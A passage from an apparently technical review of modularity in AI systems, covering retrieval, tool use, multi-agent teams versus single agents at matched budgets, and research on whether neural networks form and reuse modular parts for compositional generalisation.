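Experts placed side by side keep their own neurons, so the order of neurons within each expert doesn't matter. But they all read from and write to the same residual stream. A direction that represents a legal term in one model may represent something unrelated in another, even if both streams have the same number of dimensions. A LoRA adapter has the same problem, because its matrices A and B are fitted to the activations of one particular model.

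This limits reuse even within a family. With BAR, replacing the code expert takes little compute, but upgrading the anchor model means retraining every expert. Averaging whole models' predictions, as Branch-Train-Merge does, doesn't require matching internals but still requires a common vocabulary. Models that exchange only written text don't need matching internals or a common vocabulary.

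## When does it help to split a system into tools and agents?

A system whose parts exchange text can combine a language model with a searchable database, a calculator or other models from any family. Salatiello counts these systems as architectural modularity, along with mixture-of-experts layers. People can read the messages between the parts, which makes the parts easier to check and replace than experts that share a residual stream. But a part can use another part's information only if it is included in a message.

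### A database the model can search

A language model stops learning facts when its training ends. Retrieval lets it use documents outside its parameters:

1. **Index.** A program splits the documents into passages. A separate network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. **Query.** The same network turns the user's question into a list of numbers.
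3. **Passages.** The program finds the passages whose lists best match the question's.
4. **Answer.** The language model receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer.

Suppose each list has only two numbers. In a staff handbook, the passage on annual leave is (0.9, 0.1) and the one on opening hours is (0.2, 0.8). The question "How much holiday do I get?" becomes (0.8, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.74 for annual leave and 0.32 for opening hours, so the model receives the passage on leave.

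If the allowance rises from 25 to 28 days, someone edits the passage and indexes it again, and the next answer can use the new figure without any training. The edits inside networks described in section six were less dependable, because a changed fact didn't always carry over to related questions. A database edit affects every question that retrieves the passage, but the search may instead return an old copy of the handbook from elsewhere in the index.

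The model also depends on the search. If the search misses the right passage, the model may guess from its training or rely on an irrelevant passage. If the search succeeds for 90% of questions and the model then reads the passage correctly 95% of the time, only about 86% of questions get a correct answer from the database. But developers can check the retrieved passages to see whether the search or the model failed.

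### Tools and coordinators

A tool works in a similar way. The model writes a function call, which names a program and its inputs, such as multiply(4817, 236). Ordinary software runs the program and adds the result, 1,136,812, to the text the model is reading. The model does the routing itself by writing the call. A calculator is about as clear a module as a system can have, because its designers know exactly what it does and can test it separately. But the model still has to call it at the right time with the right numbers.

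An agent repeats this process, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Some systems go further and let one agent direct others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an example from June 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who had been sceptical of such systems, quotes the main details:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan, because it loses earlier text once its context (everything it can read at one time) exceeds 200,000 tokens.
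2. It divides the question into subtasks. Each subagent receives an objective, a format for its report, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its subtask.
3. Three to five subagents search at the same time, each with its own context.
4. They report their main findings to the lead agent, which combines them.

If five subagents each read 150,000 tokens, they cover 750,000 in total, far more than one context can hold. If each then writes a 2,000-token report, the lead agent has only 10,000 tokens to read, but it never sees anything the subagents left out.

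On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a job that is easy to split by company.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% therefore reflects both the team's structure and its much higher token use.

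### Are the agents specialised?

Anthropic's lead agent and subagents use different models and do different jobs, so they are different modules. The subagents differ from one another only in their instructions, so if two of them swapped subtasks before starting, the final report would probably be about as good. Each subagent is specialised only for the length of the task, but losing one during that time would remove one topic from the report and leave the others intact.

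Copies that each attempt the whole problem have no such division of labour. Like Simon's insulated rooms from the first section, they are separate but all do the same thing.

Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't necessarily help. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a three-role team, including a planner, with one agent that made the same number of model calls. The team scored 0.015 higher, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times the compute, the team only tied with the single agent.

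### Two limits on dividing the work

Suppose a task takes one agent 100 minutes, and 90 of those minutes are work that can be divided. Ten agents can finish that part in nine minutes, but the other ten minutes remain, so the task takes 19 minutes and is done about 5.3 times faster. No number of agents could make it more than ten times faster. This calculation, known as Amdahl's law, leaves out the time agents spend communicating, so the real gain would be smaller.

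The other limit is reliability. If a task has five steps that depend on each other, and each succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A single agent faces the same odds, but giving each step to a different agent adds four handovers. If each handover loses something essential 2% of the time, the success rate falls to 71%. A team can also check its work. If checks caught and fixed half the errors in each step, the success rate before handover losses would rise from 77% to 88%. Splitting a chain of steps therefore makes it more reliable only if the extra checking prevents more errors than the handovers cause.

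### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison of the studies here. They tested nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on six sets of tasks that require many steps and tools. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In independent teams, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
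- In centralised teams, a coordinator assigns work and checks it.
- In decentralised teams, agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator but also let agents talk to each other.

All the systems had the same tools and instructions. Kim and colleagues also matched the total number of iterations, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team. These are the average success rates:

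| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

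The relative changes range from a gain of 80.8% in financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% for independent teams in planning. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

The records of individual runs suggest why. For a question about a merger, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, but only the crafting agent's work was necessary, because the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

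Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule fits financial analysis, software and planning. It fits less well for office tasks, where debate helped a little even though a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and for command-line tasks, where teams gained almost nothing even though a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The rule fit better when they looked at individual models, matching 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set for software and command-line work, though each combination had only 20 tasks.

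The statistical support for an exact threshold is weak. It comes from an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and this interaction was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. They say the saturation finding survived, but the main result that survived is that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher, which doesn't show where teams stop helping.

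Independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

In a small follow-up on web research, mixing stronger and weaker models brought little benefit. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points above them.

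Larger teams also put more effort into coordination. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and a centralised team 27.7, and the researchers' fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four. In their own test of team sizes, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in app-building teams was lowest at about eight agents, though this doesn't measure the quality of the apps.

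### Teams against a single model with the same budget

Five agents that debate for three rounds make about 15 model calls, so a fair comparison should let a single model use extra computation too, for example by answering the question several times and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five agents' first answers 74.7%. The discussion that followed those first answers therefore used more computation and lowered accuracy.

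Across nine studies, teams of agents averaged 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget. The gap was only 1.2 points where the studies explicitly matched a resource such as thinking tokens or iterations. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they tied with or lost to repeated answers. Six of the studies were sceptical audits, so we can't infer from the average gap how often teams help in general.

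Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, found no clear difference between debate and voting. On a multiple-choice exam, debate scored 56.7%, and voting scored an estimated 58.1% with the same number of tokens.

One of the nine studies, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), tested newer reasoning models on questions that require several linked facts. It compared one agent with five team designs, using four models. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the disadvantage of splitting nearly disappeared for three of the team designs, which scored 42.0% or more, compared with 42.6% for the single agent. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, when the models hardly reasoned. The questions involved only text and no tools, so they leave out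 much of what agents do.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026) reached a more favourable result with current models. For the same total budget, several teams of ten agents beat both a larger number of separate agents and one big team. The paper also compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B, a relatively cheap model, with the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. One GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one Qwen team at translating a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. But eight Qwen teams, which cost the same as five GPT-5.6-sol agents, scored 52.0 to the agents' 47.9. At that price, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks.

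These comparisons count the best of several attempts, which favors systems whose scores vary more. Suppose one system always scores 48, while another scores 40 or 56 with equal probability. Both average 48, but the best of four attempts by the second system averages 55. GPT-5.6-sol varied little from run to run, so extra runs barely raised its best score. The advantage is useful only if there is a way to identify the best attempt, such as a proof checker.

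Here, an outside check accepts good changes and rejects bad ones, which is one of three conditions under which *PACE* argues that communication can help. The other two are that agents hold different evidence and that different models make different mistakes. None of the three applies when copies of one model read and discuss the same exam question.

### How teams go wrong

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they often found minimal gains over single agents and identified 14 types of failure. About 42% of the failures came from the system's specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from poor coordination between agents, and the rest from inadequate checking or stopping at the wrong time. These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure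 how often teams fail. A badly specified task can also defeat a single agent, so the 37% is closer to the share of failures caused by using several agents.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents communicated over several rounds. In most of them, the agents failed to recover from a mistake or agreed too soon, and many failures began when agents first saw each other's answers. In the *PACE* experiment, debating agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of exam questions, whereas five separate answers were unanimous and wrong on only 2.4%. Agreement among agents that have read each other's answers is therefore much weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement among separate answers.

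Recent models still struggle when agents conflict with each other. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests computer tasks that involve such conflicts, such as competition for a shared resource. GPT-6 Astra passed about two thirds of the individual checks but completed only 28.7% of the tasks. It often stopped before releasing a shared lock or handing work to another agent. More reasoning effort did little to improve the other models tested.

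### The case for one agent with the full context

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 against building multi-agent systems. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which draws on a session with Cognition co-founder Walden Yan, the main objection is that information gets lost between agents. For example, if one agent makes the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird, their styles may not match. Showing both agents the full task isn't enough, because each still makes choices that the other can't see.

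Tran and Kiela state this argument mathematically. Let C be everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from it. Because M is made from C, it can't contain more information about the right answer than C does. An agent with C could always write the same messages and answer from them, so the lowest possible error rate with C is never higher than with M.

In an extreme case from the *PACE* experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose one of four candidates. Each saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate and two of the six facts that together favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The agents could have pooled their evidence, but all five mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

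Separate agents might still help because real models use long contexts imperfectly, and sometimes the material doesn't fit at all. Tran and Kiela tested the first possibility by replacing some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent was still ahead with 30% replaced, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in stages did better. Few real documents are that badly corrupted. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to ordinary use, narrowed the single agent's lead but never reversed it. The volume of material is therefore a better argument for separate contexts, as in Anthropic's search for board members.

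The mathematical argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing new. If subagents search different websites, their reports can include facts the lead agent never had. Subagents also save time, which the argument doesn't account for.

Cognition revised its position in April 2026, saying that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used multiple agents in a few specific ways. According to gu-log, a technology blog, Cognition's rule is that only one agent makes changes while the others advise. One adviser reviews code without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change. The separate context helps because the reviewer is less likely to repeat the writer's assumptions.

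Cognition and Anthropic now seem to disagree less than their 2025 positions suggest. Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems, because the agents need a shared context or depend on each other's work. Agents can search many sources without either problem, at least until the results have to be combined.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest example so far is a mathematical proof described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 agents worked in parallel on the equations of fluid flow and proved that a fluid under a smooth external force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The proof took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours converting it into a form a computer could check.

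OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Agents could communicate within their group. Later, OpenAI used its Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others, including the group that succeeded. People also helped coordinate the agents. When a smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution.

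The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly one message per 48,000 tokens. By that measure they interacted sparsely, as modules should, although OpenAI doesn't say how long or influential the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

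This shows that a very large group of agents can produce an important result, and that the limit of three or four agents that Kim and colleagues suggested doesn't apply when the budget grows with the team. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent or with agents that worked separately, so the result doesn't establish that the teamwork was necessary. The agents also used a new model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the run.

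At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a single agent would have needed about 41 years to generate the same 130 billion tokens. A more useful comparison would be to run 10,000 agents that cannot communicate, with the same model, hints and number of tokens, and use the same proof checker to see whether any of them succeeds.

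## Does modularity help with new combinations, and does it matter at scale?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts or rules that were learned in other combinations. Salatiello's example is a network that has seen white spheres and red cubes and then has to label a white cube. If it has one module for colour and another for shape, it only needs to run both as usual. It also has less to learn, because with ten colours and ten shapes the two modules have to recognise only 20 things between them, rather than 100 combinations.

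For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The task divides into sub-tasks.
2. The network's modules match that division.
3. The network reuses the same module for a sub-task in every combination.
4. Something selects the right modules and connects them in the right way.

A modular design guarantees none of these, and some tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, a small elephant is bigger than a large mouse, so a module that labeled animals "small" without information about their species would often be wrong.

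### When the designer supplies the layout

Neural module networks, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, are designed to meet all four conditions. To answer each question about an image, the system assembles a network from small trained modules, one per sub-task. A layout specifies which modules to use and how to connect them.

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested the models on yes-or-no questions such as "Is A left of B?". Each image showed five characters from a set of 36 letters and digits. With four spatial relations, there were 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the first character in a question was paired with only one second character in training, so the models trained on 144 questions and were tested on the other 4,896.

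The researchers connected three modules in different ways. In the tree layout, one module searches the image for the first character, another searches for the second, and the third compares their positions. In the chain layout, only the first module receives the image, and each later module processes the previous one's output.

The tree answered almost every new question correctly. Of two general networks for visual reasoning, MAC got 13.7% wrong and FiLM got 34.7% wrong. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it had the same kind of modules as the tree and could learn all the questions when its training included every pair. This was probably because its second module had learned to find B only in the output of the module for A, so a different first character gave it unfamiliar input. The chain did about as well as the general networks when the researchers also fed the image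 directly to every module.

Designers also have to decide how finely to divide the work. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, gave their networks the correct layout and varied the number of modules. Their images showed digits that differed in category, colour, size and lighting, with 450 possible combinations. Networks with one module per group of related sub-tasks, such as all the colours, generalised better than those with one module for everything or a separate module for each colour. Dividing the image encoder, which first processes the picture, helped most, though designers usually leave it whole.

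Even these networks often failed on new combinations when the training examples covered few different combinations. Every training set had 210,000 examples, and accuracy on familiar combinations was close to 100%, so the problem was a lack of variety.

### When training has to find the division

In most practical tasks, nobody knows the right layout, so Bahdanau and colleagues had the network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. When the tree started with a probability of 90%, the network kept it and made almost no errors. When the tree started at 10%, the network settled on the chain and got 32% or 48% of the hardest questions wrong, depending on the type of module. A realistic task could have a vast number of possible layouts, so the right one could start with a probability far below 10%.

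In another experiment, they fixed the tree layout but had the model learn which words of the question each module responded to. More varied training data made it much easier to learn a useful division of the words. The average error was 27% when each character was paired with one other in training, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied the problem more systematically, with about 20,000 models. Their tasks had between two and 32 rules, and a label showed which rule applied. In the simplest tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers, so one rule might be *x* + *y* and another 2*x* − *y*. They compared four designs:

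- a single network with no separate modules
- a modular network whose routing could depend on both the numbers and the label
- a modular network whose routing could depend only on the label
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module

The assigned modules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. When training had to learn the assignment, the modular networks beat the single network only slightly. Giving the router only the label helped somewhat, but the modules still specialised poorly, and they specialised worse as the number of rules grew. The single network could in principle have computed the same answers as the perfectly assigned modules, so the difference in performance comes from what training finds.

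Some modules also went almost unused. One of the paper's measures of this is 1 − *R* × *p*, where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of work that goes to the least-used one. If there are four modules and the least-used handles 5% of the work, the score is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. Random routing scores zero, the best possible score, but produces no specialisation. Load balancing in a mixture-of-experts model can therefore succeed without giving the experts different jobs.

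Mittal and colleagues gave every model unlimited fresh data, which removes a main advantage people claim for modularity, that it helps models learn from fewer examples. They also used the same generic training settings throughout, so modular networks might have done better with more tuning. Their tests on unfamiliar data used larger numbers or longer sequences, not combinations withheld from training.

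### Do networks reuse their parts?

A network can have a part for a rule and still fail to use it when the same rule appears elsewhere. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to check this with learned masks:

1. Train a network on the full task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a score that sets its probability of staying in the network, initially 90%.
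3. Run the network on one sub-task with randomly chosen weights switched off according to these probabilities. Adjust the scores to keep the answers correct, while a penalty favours switching weights off.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 50%. These form the subnetwork for the sub-task.
5. Test the subnetwork alone. Then invert the mask, which removes the subnetwork, and test what remains.

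Networks that had learned both addition and multiplication showed some specialisation. The masks selected partly separate weights for the two operations, with more sharing near the inputs and outputs than in the middle.

To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same adder for both. Only the last two digits of each sum counted, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

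| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Only those for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |

This clear double dissociation shows that the network learned addition twice, although such a result would normally be good evidence of modularity. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing an adder is difficult because the network first has to move *c* and *d* to where the adder takes its inputs. Ordinary weights transform numbers as they pass them on, and training rarely produces weights that deliver both pairs in the same format.

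Spare capacity also seems to discourage reuse. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise digits in a series of tasks that differed only in how the researchers scrambled the pixels. The tasks shared few weights until the network began to run out of unused ones, even though it could have learned a new first layer to undo each scrambling and reused the other layers.

The last test used SCAN, a set of simple commands in which "jump twice" becomes "JUMP JUMP". The researchers trained networks on all kinds of commands, then learned a mask from a smaller set that included "jump" alone and other actions in combinations, but no combinations with "jump". The remaining subnetwork did badly on combinations with "jump". In one network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". If the network had been applying a general rule for "twice", the other commands should have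 been enough to preserve that rule.

This is good evidence that the networks used different weights for different combinations, but the test is a little too strict, because a network could have one shared part for "twice" and still need a few weights to feed "jump" into it. A mask learned without examples of "jump twice" might remove those weights.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) obtained more favourable results by looking for the parts of a compound rule. In one task, a network had to find the odd one out among four images. Three showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke the rule. They learned one mask for "inside" and another for "touching", then tested each resulting subnetwork alone and the full network without it.

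In many cases, removing one subnetwork harmed performance on its own half of the rule more than on the other half. The small language model BERT-Small showed similar divisions in grammatical agreement tasks, more reliably when it had first been trained on general text. But the division was often incomplete. In one set of image networks, the part for "touching" was fairly separate, while the part for the number of shapes was spread more widely. Three of the results did not differ significantly from those of randomly initialised networks, so the search for subnetworks can itself produce some apparent separation.

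These results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, who did not look for subnetworks for single operations such as "repeat". Lepori and colleagues did, but they didn't test whether the same subnetwork served new combinations. They also point out that separate parts don't guarantee the right answer. A network that represents colour and shape separately could still call a blue circle red if blue had been very rare in training.

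### When can training recover the right modules?

The data have to contain enough information to separate the sub-tasks. If every red object were a cube and every cube were red, no amount of data would show which features belong to the colour and which to the shape.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, studied when a network can recover modules from examples of their combined behaviour. They proved that, under certain conditions, it can do so without training on an exponential number of combinations. For example, ten modules that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, but the network can recover the modules from far fewer. It recovers them only up to a linear transformation, so it may find mixtures such as *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* instead of *a* and *b*. In experiments that met these conditions, networks trained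 on many related tasks could learn behaviour that generalised to new combinations.

Their networks were hypernetworks, in which one network generates the weights of another. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that such modules are entangled because the same parameters generate them all. A system may therefore combine functions correctly without having parts that developers can edit independently.

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) predict from theory that an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the number of input dimensions grows, while a suitable modular network needs no more. A simple example shows why the difference could be large. Five inputs with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations, but if the answer is the sum of five separate functions of one input each, there are only 50 values to learn.

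The theory assumes that the task has the same modular form as the network, that each module receives only a few features, and that the answer is the sum of the modules' outputs. It also treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which real networks only approximate.

In practice, training again had trouble finding the right features for each module. On a task built from sine waves, an ordinary modular network needed more examples than a non-modular one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training. For each possible choice of features, they calculated the smallest weights that would fit the data, expecting the wrong features to need larger weights. They adjusted the features to reduce these weights, then trained the network as usual.

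With this step, the modular network needed fewer examples than either alternative. It also did better at classifying several photographs at once, including combinations of classes it had never seen together. The step isn't always essential. In a variant of the sine task, the ordinary modular network had a loss of 0.56, compared with 1.30 for the non-modular network, and adding the step reduced the loss to 0.39. The number of examples needed still rose with the number of dimensions, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

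Training is easier when the wiring already matches the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a small network that processes two inputs in separate channels before combining them. One of its training targets was a bell-shaped surface, which a network can compute by squaring each input, adding the squares and applying one more function to the sum. The channels learned quadratic functions, and the network generalised far outside its training range.

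*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies the question theoretically for language models that learn from worked solutions. It distinguishes skills, which are single operations, from routing, which determines what information each operation uses, and gives sufficient conditions for training to recover both. A model that has recovered a skill can use it wherever the necessary inputs are available, while a memorised solution works only in contexts like the original. The theorem doesn't show that any particular large model meets the conditions.

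### The objection from scale

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A hand-designed tree layout is the kind of knowledge Sutton expects general learning to make unnecessary.

Bahdanau and colleagues' results give this some support. With one partner per character, the general MAC network got 13.7% of new questions wrong, but with 18 partners it got only 0.5% wrong. Both training sets had a million examples, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number. However, 18 of 35 possible partners is about half of all the combinations, and no collection of text covers half of the possible sentences.

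Larger experiments suggest that coverage can be less complete. In 2020, *-CFQ* found that new combinations of familiar elements in questions remained difficult at every size of training set, though more data kept helping. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) finds that increasing the data and the size of a standard network is enough for it to handle new combinations, provided the training examples cover the space of tasks well. The paper also proves that the number of neurons such a network needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules in the task, not the number of combinations.

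When these networks generalised, a linear readout of their activity could recover the components of the task. Scale may therefore produce some of the structure that designers would otherwise build in. But a readout shows only that the information is separable, not that the network processes each component separately. The same limit applies to the direction that tracked motion in Saha and colleagues' networks.

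Salatiello's case for modularity rests partly on the weaknesses of systems without it. The February 2026 paper lists poor compositional skills and difficulty with unfamiliar data among the problems of current AI, and cites studies from 2018 to 2024 for the first. Progress since then has weakened this argument considerably. But the leading AI models did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the test launched in March 2026, they scored under 1%, while people could solve every environment, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

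In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The scores make it hard to argue that large, generally trained models can't cope with new problems, but they don't show whether the model solves these problems by reusing separate internal parts. The gap of almost 30 points shows that the design of the system around a model still matters.

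The argument from efficiency has held up better. Salatiello notes that language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which would take a person thousands of years to read. The paper estimates that training GPT-3 used about 400 times as much energy as a human brain uses in 18 years. But it isn't clear that modularity would close this gap, since DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, also trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

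Salatiello also appeals to the No Free Lunch Theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and concludes that AI needs specialised modules. The theorem only weakly supports this conclusion, because a set of modules and the router that chooses among them form a single learning method, to which the theorem also applies. It implies that a system needs assumptions suited to the problems it will face, but these could come from its data or training as well as from separate modules.

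### Do sparse experts answer the objection?

Another reply to Sutton is that scaling has itself favoured a modular design. Many of the largest language models now use mixture-of-experts layers. Salatiello cites their growing use as part of the evidence for a broader move towards modularity.

This is a good reply to the claim that scaling requires one undivided network, but a weak reply to Sutton. Developers of ordinary mixtures let training decide what each expert learns, which is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*. The tree layout, by contrast, was based on a person's analysis of the question.

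The success of experts is also weak evidence about whether modularity helps with new combinations. Experts mainly reduce computation, and they can do this without a meaningful division of labour. In the MoEfication experiments, for instance, T5-Large kept most of its performance even when its neurons were grouped at random. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests, which used a fixed amount of training data, adding experts eventually made mathematical reasoning worse.

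EMO, the model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained to use its experts in groups, allows a more direct comparison. Making the experts more modular made the model easier to divide but not more capable overall. However, none of the tests deliberately withheld combinations of skills from training.
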